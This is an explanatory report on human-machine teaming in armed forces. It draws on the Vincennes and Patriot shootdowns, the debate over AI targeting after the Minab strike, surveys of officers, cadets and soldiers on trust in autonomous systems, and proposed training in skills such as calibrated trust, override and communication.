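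Rogers was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and his large screen could not show altitude. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry estimated that he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Meanwhile, the ship's computers were automatically sending the correct altitude to other ships. Moments after he turned the firing key, the data link showed the aircraft at 12,500 feet. The regional commander, who had approved the engagement by radio, had no usable data link and had to rely on the ship's reports.

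Later that day, the ship's written report put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. One crew member remembered that figure, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. The report may therefore have described an aircraft that the ship had already destroyed. The error also reached the public when Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially announced that the plane had been at 7,000 to 9,000 feet and diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

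### Could better communication have saved the airliner?

Two design faults contributed to the errors. The identification readout did not follow the aircraft, and the large screen did not show altitude. Procedures made the errors worse. Standing orders were to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". Rogers had also reorganised his team for the Gulf, so his air adviser had to both judge the threat and talk to headquarters by radio. This left an inexperienced officer in the post that normally provided a second check. That officer struggled with his console, and the missile supervisor pressed a button more than 20 times to request an authorisation that had not yet come.

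Communication with the airliner also failed. Fogarty found that the radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing, and that the pilots were probably too busy after take-off to monitor the distress frequency.

About three minutes before the missiles hit, an officer inside the ship jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it, but nobody took on the job of checking. The coordinator had queried the aircraft's transponder again after the F-14 report and received only the ordinary code, but this evidence against the F-14 label did not change his mind or anyone else's.

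The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude report influenced the decision to fire. Crist thought that the adviser's final message may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles away could still attack. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The timing is also uncertain. On the recorded track, the airliner was about 11.5 miles away when Rogers turned the key, but the coordinator testified that he reported a descent at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. If he remembered the distances correctly, these reports came too late to affect the decision. Crowe placed the first one earlier, between 15 and 12 miles.

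A correct altitude report in the last half-minute would have removed one reason to fire, but Rogers would still have believed that an F-14 was heading for his ship and ignoring his warnings. Challenging the F-14 label three minutes earlier would probably have helped more, because there was still time to query the transponder with the readout set correctly.

The captain of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and two of his crew identified it as an airliner. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The comparison shows that enough information was available, although the same crew might not have used it well in the *Vincennes*'s position.

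### Research on stress

Fogarty recommended a study of how combat stress affects people on ships with complex command systems. Crist suggested building measures of human performance into battle simulations to find out how peak workloads affect the players. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

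In 1990 the Navy began Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research programme on how shipboard teams make decisions when information is ambiguous and time is short. Cannon-Bowers and Salas, known for their work on shared mental models, were prominent in it. The programme aimed training at the team as a whole as well as at the individual operator.

The focus on stress drew attention away from other causes. A 1992 thesis, whose abstract The Black Vault reproduces, noted that recent studies of the incident had centred on stress and offered organisational factors as another explanation. Stress may have distorted the coordinator's reports, but it does not explain why the identification readout was fixed over an airfield or why an inexperienced officer was in the checking post. Fogarty's more practical training proposal was to fly some target drones like airliners, with the right codes, close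 to simulated enemies, so that crews would have to decide when not to fire.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

The Patriot system defends against both aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator intervenes. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft are common and easier to misidentify. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army.

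On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the aircraft displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no answer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen.

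The design problem was that the computer's criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The RAF Board of Inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq had. The Tornado also had a transponder fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit might not have shown. The procedural failures included a return route that did not allow for the Patriots' arcs of fire. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, but these might not have helped if the transponder had lost all power.

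The crew had little chance to ask anyone else. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a wider picture of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Someone who knew the return routes could have told them that a Tornado was due, but asking through a relay would have used up part of the minute they had.

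Waiting might have worked without any message, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms. Their failure to doubt the symbol was partly a result of this training, as well as an example of the automation bias measured in experiments.

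The best opportunity to prevent the shootdown probably came much earlier. The Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's transponder had answered any query during the mission, yet nobody told the crew that it was not responding. The crew could have followed an established procedure for a failed transponder if they had known about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete a transponder check with a control authority after take-off. This check would let people on the ground report a fault that the aircraft's own warning system had missed.

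### An order with two meanings

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not engage until someone made a launcher ready. This safeguard depended on everyone remembering that the system could then fire automatically.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted to prepare to fire but did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher engaged at once. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to his aircraft carrier and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

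Better communication might well have changed this outcome. If a battery had replied, "We are in automatic, and ready means fire," the director could have withdrawn his order. To give that reply, the crew would have had to understand the system's state and be willing to question its battalion. Airlines had tried to teach a similar habit in their cockpit automation courses in the 1990s. A better design would have let the crew make the launchers ready without also permitting them to fire, so the outcome would not have depended on this reply.

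### Trust, training and the contractor

Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted Patriot naively and had not prepared crews to supervise it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had used less experienced crews and trained them less. Training before the 2003 war concentrated on qualifying people to join a crew, and the Army's own board criticised its reliance on "rote drills" instead of critical thinking. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

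The Army then added similar incidents to its training and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that operators moved on before they became proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper, which gives his account weight but also means he was not a neutral judge, since the accidents confirmed his earlier position.

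*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents further back, to how armed forces buy software. Contractors usually design a system from fixed requirements, and operators try it only when major changes have become too expensive. Hawley recalled that "an insect could land on" one early Patriot interface and change the settings, yet the Army fielded it. The article also cites a Patriot battery that failed in 1991 to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software lost accuracy when it ran for a long time. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

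That was a failure of communication between users and developers, which better teamwork inside the battery could not have corrected. The argument also fits the *Vincennes*. Fogarty praised Aegis for working as designed, but the design left altitude off the captain's screen. Hawley makes a similar complaint about military procurement, so the two accounts are compatible. They lead to different first steps because a unit commander can change training within months but has little influence on a contractor's design.

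### The Minab school strike

In 2026, a deadly strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *Military Times* connects the hearing to both the strike and Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system.

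The strike has become part of the debate about AI targeting, but this does not establish that Maven or any other AI tool chose the school. Without a record of who or what proposed the target, what the people who approved it could see, and how long they had, that claim remains an allegation. The *Vincennes* inquiry shows why such records matter, because its data tapes contradicted what several crew members sincerely remembered and what the Pentagon had first announced.

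### What investigations miss

Investigators know how an accident ended, so they can easily pick out the one message that should have stopped it. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand because he had not done so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, because the crews had followed their training.

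Missing evidence can also affect an investigation's findings. Recordings from the *Vincennes* showed which buttons many operators had pressed, but not what the captain and his air adviser had done at their consoles. The Americans also lacked the airliner's flight recorder. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* on the Tornado is a non-technical version, for Parliament, of a longer Board report.

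The institutions that ran the inquiries also had an interest in the findings. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder in a release quoted in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), whereas the British Board listed eight contributory factors, most on the American side or in coalition planning. In the *Vincennes* case, Carlucci had an administrative censure withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

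Errors that crews prevent usually go unreported. Investigators recorded the judgement of the crew of the *Sides* only because another ship fired. Hawley mentions rumours of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991, but because no friendly aircraft was lost, the Army came away with more confidence in the system. He counts 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in 2003, two of which brought down friendly aircraft. This gives an error rate for shots fired, but judging the crews would also require knowing how many false tracks they recognised and did not fire on.

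## Surveys and interviews with service members

Few service members ever face a crisis like the one aboard the *Vincennes*, so investigators can learn from only a handful of crews. Surveys and interviews reach many more people. Researchers have asked cadets, soldiers and senior officers what they want from machine team members and what they fear about them, and many of the answers concern hypothetical machines described in the questionnaire. The Royal Air Force survey of instructors dealt instead with the skills of aircrew.

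### Machines that take orders and machines that give them

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argued in 2023 that armed forces are more likely to end up with "minotaurs", teams in which an AI system directs people, than with the "centaurs" usually pictured in a future force, in which people direct machines. In a minotaur team, software might decide where a checkpoint is needed and send a sergeant's section to guard it, while in a centaur team the sergeant might send a robot to look round a corner.

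*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and Sparrow, found that American cadets preferred to have a human in charge, although junior personnel are commonly assumed to trust AI in future wars. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a US Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. The best test of this claim would compare cadets with and without such training.

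Training cadets to accept a machine's orders makes sense only if the orders are worth accepting. Henschke distinguishes people's trust in a system from whether the system is trustworthy, and he would teach service members when to question an AI's commands. A sergeant can ask a human officer why a checkpoint matters, and somebody must still be able to answer her if software chose the location. Sparrow expects that local people would react badly to a soldier who told them a computer had sent him.

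### A survey experiment with officers and cadets

Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, describes a more detailed test of what makes officers trust a machine. In October 2023 he surveyed nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a war against a near-equal enemy, in which American forces used a new AI technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine attributes of the technology, including its use, results and oversight, and officers rated their trust in partnering with it from 1 to 5. One scenario might feature a supervised reconnaissance drone that seldom misidentifies targets, and another an unsupervised strike drone that misidentifies them more often. Comparing the ratings shows how much each attribute affects trust, without asking officers to explain their answers.

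Officers trusted the technology more when its task was not lethal, when people supervised it and when it was precise. Their trust fell sharply for autonomous strikes. Trust was also higher when the technology kept civilian casualties low, protected friendly forces and contributed most to the mission, and when its use complied with international law. A lack of oversight reduced trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from any strike system that had no accountable human. Another would accept civilian deaths only if the system saved at least as many American soldiers.

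Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a new technology will perform as expected. But complying with international law does not make a drone more reliable, so the ratings probably mix performance trust with moral trust. More training with the drone might change performance trust but probably not moral trust.

The more than 800 ratings came from fewer than 100 officers who happened to be studying at two colleges. Lushenko acknowledges that these officers do not represent the US military. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports on officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, also from a survey at the two colleges in October 2023. Lushenko again found that trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The officers answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, before many of them could have worked with AI agents on a staff.

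In November 2023 Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly if those systems contributed most to the mission. Lushenko reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so it is unclear whether they would matter in a real unit. If they are large, a lieutenant might accept a target from a drone that his colonel would have rejected, and the two would need to agree on a standard before the mission.

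Sparrow warns against simply deferring to cadets because they grew up with digital technology, which is how people often explain such gaps. Familiarity may show people that some old fears were unfounded, but it may also stop them noticing that others were justified. Cadets also have less experience than war college students, and few of them have had to answer for a mistaken strike.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. In the podcast he attributes this to military culture, in which senior leaders describe AI as a game-changer that the country needs to stay ahead of its enemies. An officer who supports buying a targeting system may therefore still check each of its recommendations by hand in wartime. In another of Lushenko's surveys, on drone strikes, US Army chaplains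 sometimes considered a strike legitimate but supported it less. A survey that measures only one of trust, support and legitimacy may therefore be a poor guide to the other two.

### Interviews with Australian officers

Interviews let respondents give reasons, which a five-point scale does not. In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert. The Australian Army's research centre funded the study.

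The officers generally did not want to hand core military functions to fully autonomous machines. They preferred the word "optimisation" to "replacement", and some feared that soldiers would be left with whatever jobs were hard to automate. They were concerned about status as well as reliability. The Australian Army prides itself on close combat, and one officer described it as a light infantry army that sees technology as something soldiers have to carry on their backs. Soldiers would become supervisors if robots did the fighting. Neads and colleagues therefore conclude that automation's greatest benefit, keeping people out of danger, is also the greatest obstacle to its acceptance.

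Officers worried less about communicating with machines than about how better communication links affect relations between people. Australian doctrine calls for mission command, but several officers said that digital systems encouraged senior commanders to intervene in small tactical decisions. One complained that decision-making authority had gone to the people with the least situational awareness. A robot vehicle that reports continuously to headquarters could make this worse by giving generals more chances to overrule the captain beside it.

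The strongest evidence on reliance concerns software that armies already had. Battle management systems show commanders where friendly units are on a digital map. On one British exercise, limited bandwidth left some positions out of date, so the staff began to check every location by radio and eventually went back to paper maps. Australian officers described colleagues who switched such systems off or ignored them when they fell short of expectations. One officer recalled a 2017 exercise in which a brigade commander was committed to the new system, but his staff kept working in the old way and used the system as a slide show for him without his noticing.

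The paper maps were a reasonable response if the staff could not tell which positions were old. A display that showed the age of each position might have let them keep using the accurate ones. Another officer said that the Army avoided thorough security tests of its network for fear that finding weaknesses would damage users' confidence. Avoiding the tests may preserve trust for a while, but it leaves users unable to judge when to trust the network.

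Some officers instead feared that people would rely on machines too much. They thought "weak-minded officers" might leave decisions to machines, or that a commander might hesitate to overrule a computer because she would later have to justify her choice in court. The second fear is a reason to record why an officer accepts a recommendation as well as why she rejects one, so that agreeing with the machine is not easier than overruling it.

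Some of the officers Neads and colleagues interviewed suggested that soldiers would be slow to swap their rifles for an autonomous system, but the researchers did not ask any soldiers. Hepworth and colleagues cite the study when they write that machines are changing from tools to teammates. Neads and colleagues examine that vision, and many of their interviewees doubted that the technology was ready for it.

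An earlier survey, conducted in 2019, questioned far more Australians, all of them officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* examines how the risks and benefits they perceived affected their willingness to deploy alongside autonomous weapons. According to Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020), a significant majority of the 800 respondents were unwilling. The article presents this as the view of frontline personnel, although the respondents were students. Lushenko's American cadets seemed more trusting, but the Australians answered four years earlier, in another country, and about weapons specifically, whereas many of Lushenko's scenarios involved machines that did not attack anyone.

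### What soldiers ask of a machine

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, asked people lower in the hierarchy. They work at a US Army centre that develops weapons, and they surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, after field exercises and online between December 2023 and September 2024. The soldiers answered four questionnaires:

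- 88 wrote free-text answers about fully autonomous lethal weapons
- 140 rated statements about robots on the battlefield
- 22 stated how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its output
- 10 did the same under strict and loose rules for opening fire

The soldiers expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal and more likely to survive, but did not regard them as teammates or battle buddies. Their views on lethal use ranged from refusing it altogether to letting the machine identify and attack targets alone. They were more comfortable with machines that watch for targets and identify them. They judged a weapon as a whole, and their doubts concerned batteries, weather and network connections as well as software.

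They also wanted the machine to report its status, its conclusions and how it had reached them. They wanted control at every stage of an attack, including an emergency stop. Jamming could block the stop command, which is one reason a commander sets limits in advance under meaningful human command.

Some of these wishes conflict. Soldiers expected autonomous weapons to reduce their workload, but some said they would have to stay close to the weapon and be more vigilant to make sure it was working. A soldier who guards an autonomous weapon may have less time to watch for the enemy than one without it. Whether the weapon saves work depends on how much checking it needs, and a questionnaire cannot measure that.

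The accuracy soldiers wanted also depended on the question. In free-text answers they demanded at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly troops and civilians. But the 22 soldiers who set confidence levels for particular targets and stages of an attack asked for an average of only 70–80%. If the system's stated confidence were accurate, a soldier who acted on identifications made with 75% confidence would be wrong one time in four. The soldiers may have had less dangerous steps in mind, such as taking a closer look, or may not have thought of confidence as an error rate. Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution because so few people answered.

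*"An Ideal Human"*, a 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues that Maathuis and Cools cite, reports that people outside the armed forces also expect an AI team member to be nearly flawless. Because it did not include service members, the study cannot show what a crew would tolerate. Neads and colleagues note that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. A soldier who expects perfection may therefore abandon a useful robot after its first mistake, as the British staff abandoned their digital map.

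Service members may demand perfect accuracy partly because of how researchers ask. When the only question is how accurate a weapon should be, respondents can answer "100%" without giving anything up. The cadets in Lushenko's study rated combinations of features in which a less accurate system might also contribute more to the mission, and they accepted some inaccuracy. Surveys would give engineers more useful guidance if they asked soldiers to choose between a slow robot that is right 98% of the time and a fast one that is right 90% of the time.

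In 2022 Sawant and colleagues studied what soldiers expect of an AI teammate in route clearance, the job of clearing bombs and obstacles from roads. Maathuis and Cools conclude from the study that two-way communication and mutual understanding are important. Eighteen active-duty soldiers who had done route reconnaissance, a related task, said in interviews that they would trust an AI teammate more if it communicated clearly, explained its decisions and gave timely updates. When they had little time to decide, they wanted it to give them mission-critical information. On a road with a suspected bomb, "stop, disturbed earth 40 metres ahead on the left" would serve them better than a full account of the sensor data.

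### Why answers and behaviour can differ

Service members' stated attitudes sometimes match their behavior. The Fort Carson drivers who gave their robot vehicles very low ratings did many tasks by hand that the vehicles could have done. In interviews, route reconnaissance soldiers asked for explanations. In a virtual reality simulation based on those interviews, participants whose AI teammate explained its recommendations detected more threats and reported less workload. Adding spoken messages to the visual display improved their situational awareness. But the aviators Vogl and colleagues studied did worse with displays that explained what the automation was doing, so people may ask for explanations they have no time to use.

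In other cases, service members' stated views do not match how they respond to a system in use. West Point cadets reported about as much trust in AI as the public did but followed its wrong advice far less often. F-16 pilots resisted an automatic collision avoidance system that many later came to value.

A scenario on paper removes the pressure of combat. Lushenko's officers could take their time deciding whether a supervised drone was preferable to an autonomous one, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. An officer who sincerely says she would check every target may be unable to when ten arrive at once, and may then accept them all without checking.

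Mezzacappa and colleagues say that future surveys should ask soldiers about specific systems after they have used them, or at least seen them work, to reduce abstract speculation. Soldiers who would have to make decisions most wanted direct experience with a weapon in difficult conditions, followed by the experience of other soldiers. They also wanted test results from disinterested third parties. Even experienced people disagree when they work with a machine in different roles. Lushenko describes a 2017 study in which the soldiers who call in air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, a finding that drone operators contested.

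Rank affects what service members say about machines and whether they can act on their views. A colonel can decline to use a robot, but a private who distrusts it usually has to take it along. He may then steer it by hand or check its map against his own, and a survey that asks only about willingness to deploy the robot will not record this. Officers may also give the answers their service expects. West Point made "The Human and the Machine" its special academic theme for 2024–25, according to Defense One (2026). Whatever cadets learned about AI that year, they also learned that their superiors considered it important.

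Researchers can reduce these problems by also observing the people they question. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes a study in which cadets received Spot, a four-legged robot, during a large training exercise. The researchers spent only a couple of minutes explaining its features and let the cadets decide whether and how to use it. In a study like this, researchers could also ask cadets beforehand what they would trust the robot to do, then compare the answers with what the cadets did when tired and short of time.

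## What training in non-technical skills should cover

The cadets who took a robot on exercise had almost no instruction. Between 2019 and 2022, four groups of researchers listed the skills that a proper course should teach, mostly by asking which findings about human teams still apply when one member is a machine.

### Four lists of skills

Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, began with three difficulties: people expect machines to behave like people, machines differ in how much they decide for themselves, and teams often divide the work badly. They then searched research on human teams for skills and traits that help with similar problems. For example, people from different cultures also misread one another, and research on such teams recommends perspective taking, the skill of working out how a situation looks to someone else. Dubrow and Orvis marked each skill or trait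 as something to train, to select people for, or both. An air force could train people in role clarity but would have to recruit for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to new experience.

In *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (2020), Anania, Atkinson and colleagues at the US Navy's centre for training systems reviewed earlier research and the human factors behind past mishaps. They settled on three areas: communication, trust and the balance of workload. Within these they grouped nine kinds of knowledge, skill and attitude, from knowing how the system works to being willing to get a second opinion.

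Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, in *There's no "I" in HAT*, argue that the skills people need depend on how much responsibility the machine has, including the risk of what it does, and on how complex the team and its task are. For example, people may trust a home-care robot to water their plants but not to shave their faces. In every team, people need to know what the machine can do and who has which role. Adaptability and calibrated trust matter more as the machine's tasks get riskier, and monitoring skills matter more when there are several machines or they are far away.

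The National Academies committee's 2022 chapter on training deals more with research needs than with course content, but it names four things that each person has to learn: their own role, the AI teammate, how to interact with it, and how to interact with the human teammates. The committee worried that all this might overwhelm an operator.

All four groups agree that people should practise with the machine and must learn what it can and cannot do, who does what, and when to trust it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rebensky and colleagues took several items from Dubrow and Orvis, and all four groups drew on much the same research on human teams. None of them tested whether people with the listed skills work better with a machine, and Dubrow and Orvis describe their list as a hypothesis.

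The lists are least convincing on personality. Dubrow and Orvis suggest that agreeable people may accept an AI system's decisions without fully understanding how it reached them, and count this as an advantage. Among people who approve targets, such acceptance would be automation bias. Rebensky and colleagues would give machines a human-like appearance and manner so that people can take the machine's perspective more easily, but Dubrow and Orvis treat the expectation that machines will act like people as a source of error. Dubrow and Orvis's concern seems more important for a crew that has to notice when a machine's decisions have gone wrong.

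### What forces teach now

Any machine-related skills would be added to existing courses, which have their own problems. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US armed forces still use a framework of seven skills from the 1990s: decision making, adaptability, situational awareness, mission analysis, communication, assertiveness and leadership. Neither this list nor the British list of five includes trust in automation or the supervision of machines. Pollitt and colleagues are airline captains, trainers and researchers who want the training modernised, and their review was not systematic. However, earlier reviews of the US Navy's courses had also warned of stagnation.

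Britain has better data on the results. Allsop and Hurcomb asked RAF instructors to rate the non-technical skills of trainees arriving at their units. Of the 160 instructors at units that teach a specific aircraft, 50% rated new trainees below or slightly below the required standard, and 42% thought they met it. At the flying schools, which come earlier in training, 41% of 74 instructors rated new trainees below or slightly below the standard. Situational awareness and decisiveness received the lowest ratings overall.

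The weak points varied with the type of flying. In fast jets, instructors at the schools were most concerned about situational awareness, while those at the aircraft-specific units rated decisiveness lower. Allsop and Hurcomb suggest that a gap in awareness at school may show up later as a failure to decide. This would matter for work with machines, because a pilot who is slow to override a drone may not have understood what it was doing.

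The survey collected opinions from a convenience sample only once, so it cannot show whether standards have fallen. Only ten of the instructors at the aircraft-specific units came from remotely piloted aircraft, the part of the RAF where crews already work through machines.

Interviews with 36 aircrew, nearly all of them instructors, showed that assessment was inconsistent. Many relied on gut feeling, and some skimmed grade sheets that had too many boxes. The written guidance on situational awareness could be only a line or two long. The aircrew could easily spot poor awareness, but they usually judged awareness to be good when they saw no mistakes. Almost none of them knew Endsley's three levels by name, although the model is part of compulsory courses.

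Training in non-technical skills does not always change what people do. Allsop and Hurcomb cite a 2008 analysis in which courses improved attitudes but not knowledge or behaviour at work. Courses that combined lectures with practice and feedback on behaviour did better. Pollitt and colleagues report that two large reviews could not establish whether crew resource management training had made organisations safer.

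Proposals for machine-related training are easier to find than courses. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* summarises student papers from 2025 proposing more manual flying in crew resource management and lessons on the limits of AI. The same page, which the US Army's personnel staff helped to write, lists how to redesign leader training for work with machines as an open research question. Pollitt and colleagues recommend that crews learn to challenge and verify an AI system's output.

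Training has lagged behind the equipment. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, notes that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has used Maven to process imagery and pass targets on for attack, but she is still urging commanders to decide what soldiers must be able to do without such help.

### Communication

Instructors can score non-technical skills with behavioural markers, which are observable actions that count as evidence of a skill. For example, to assess whether a trainee trusts a drone appropriately, which can't be seen directly, an instructor could check whether the trainee compares the drone's position with the map before passing on its report.

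A machine can read back an order correctly without having understood it, so crews should practise asking it what it will do at the next decision point, such as which road it will take at a junction, and why. Dubrow and Orvis cite an experiment in which people drove worse when a semi-autonomous car announced what it was doing and better when it gave the reason. If the machine recognises only set phrases, crews also have to learn those.

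Crew members must also keep volunteering information to one another, even if the machine seldom provides any unprompted. A useful marker is that a crew member tells a human colleague something about the machine before the colleague asks. The evidence on this skill is better than for most of the others because of the drone-crew experiments, but nearly all of it comes from students in one simulator.

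### Situational awareness

A pilot flying with a drone has to keep track of what its software has registered, as well as the weather, the enemy and her own aircraft. One RAF instructor teaches awareness with the acronym NUTA, for "notice, understand, think ahead", which matches Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For a drone, this means noticing that it has turned, understanding why, and predicting where it will be in two minutes.

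Allsop and Hurcomb suggest trying tests in which the simulator freezes and the trainee answers such questions. The instructors they interviewed warned that a badly timed question takes up attention the trainee needs. Participants in the British experiment on machine voices left most such questions unanswered, so instructors should first try the questions on a few crews.

One sign of this skill is that someone says, unprompted, what the machine will do next, early enough to test the prediction. There is little evidence that practice helps people catch a machine's bad decisions, and crews in the ten-mission study got worse at catching them.

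### Calibrated trust

People judge a colleague partly by reputation and shared service, but to judge a machine they need its record for each function and condition. Anania and colleagues cite research in which automation that was right less than about 70% of the time could make its operators perform worse. The 70% figure is not a universal threshold, because the effect of automation also depends on how well people do the job alone.

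Before each simulator run, trainees could study the machine's test record and predict where it will succeed and fail. Afterwards, they could compare their predictions with the result. The National Academies committee says that teams need to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI. Suppose a crew overrides the drone in four of five faulty runs. If it also overrides the drone in four of five runs without a fault, it has learned to distrust the drone rather than to recognise faults.

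Crews show well-calibrated trust when they check the machine more closely in conditions where its record is poor and leave it alone where its record is good. The evidence is weakest on training, since Johnson and colleagues' calibration course maintained people's stated trust but did not help them deal with failures.

### Decision making and override

Deciding when to override a machine places more demands on a skill that RAF instructors already rate as weak. A pilot must choose whether to accept the machine's output, check it or take over, and checking may leave her too little time to act. She can make part of that decision beforehand. RAF instructors already teach trainees to plan in the form "if this happens, I will do that", and a crew could agree that if the drone leaves the road without explanation, the co-pilot will stop it.

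Often the harder step is telling a superior who believes the machine's output that it is wrong. Pollitt and colleagues cite a study in which many first officers hesitated to speak up when the captain had not made it safe to do so. Instructors should therefore sometimes play a commander who is impressed by the software and in a hurry.

The behaviour to look for is a crew member naming the discrepancy and proposing an action before the decision becomes irreversible. The Patriot shootdowns show that a missed override can be fatal, but not that a course would have prevented the mistake.

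### Tasking and leadership

A leader who delegates to a machine has to spell out her purpose and limits more fully than she would for a person. An RAF instructor described good use of a crew as "delegation and not abdication", and the same applies to a drone. The behavioural marker for this skill is that the leader names the person watching the machine and says what the machine may do without approval.

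How control passes between person and machine affects what a leader must practise. Rebensky and colleagues distinguish automation that is either on or off, automation that takes over tasks when its software estimates that people are overloaded, automation to which people assign tasks, and automation that proposes actions for a person to approve. A leader used to approving proposals may be unprepared for a system that takes over a task without approval.

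Machines may also give the orders, as in Sparrow and Henschke's minotaur teams. In 2021 *Addressing AI’s Operational Challenges*, from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, predicted that junior sailors and marines might increasingly take "direction" from machines instead of officers. They would need to practise asking which officer is responsible for an instruction. The evidence on all of this is weak and comes mainly from human teams, where people with good team management skills set goals and coordinate work better.

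### Workload

A machine takes over some work, but people then have to supervise it. CNA notes that the Air Force's uncrewed aircraft did not reduce the human work in their missions, because they added maintenance and intelligence work.

Supervision also takes attention. If an operator looks at a drone's track for three seconds in every 30, she spends a tenth of her time on it, and a drone flying at 60 km/h can stray almost 500 metres between looks. Watching four drones this way would take 40% of her time. Rebensky and colleagues warn against monitoring too little or too much. How often to check depends on how far a drone can go wrong before it does harm.

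Trainees should practise giving tasks away and taking them back, first in a quiet phase, then with more radio calls and aircraft. A trainee does this well if they hand over a task before falling behind and say aloud who now has it. Vogl and colleagues' small experiment with aviators supports handovers that people choose themselves. Research on automation that hands over tasks by itself has found good results but, according to Anania and colleagues, more bad ones.

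### Debriefing

After a flight, a human wingman can say what he saw and why he turned, but a drone may leave only a log. Anania and colleagues point out that instructors cannot give useful feedback on a machine's actions if they do not understand those actions. The crew should use recordings to compare what the machine reported with what it did before discussing why it acted that way.

A good sign in a debrief is that the crew identifies the first moment when available information contradicted the machine, and who had that information. RAF interviewees described the debrief as the keystone of awareness training, but its value against autonomy failures is still untested.

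### One exercise from briefing to debrief

Rebensky and colleagues adapt a seven-step method for working out what a mixed team needs to practise:

1. Describe the tasks.
2. List separately what people and machines do.
3. List how members must help one another.
4. Find where one member's task depends on another's.
5. Pick the critical tasks.
6. Identify the skills that these require.
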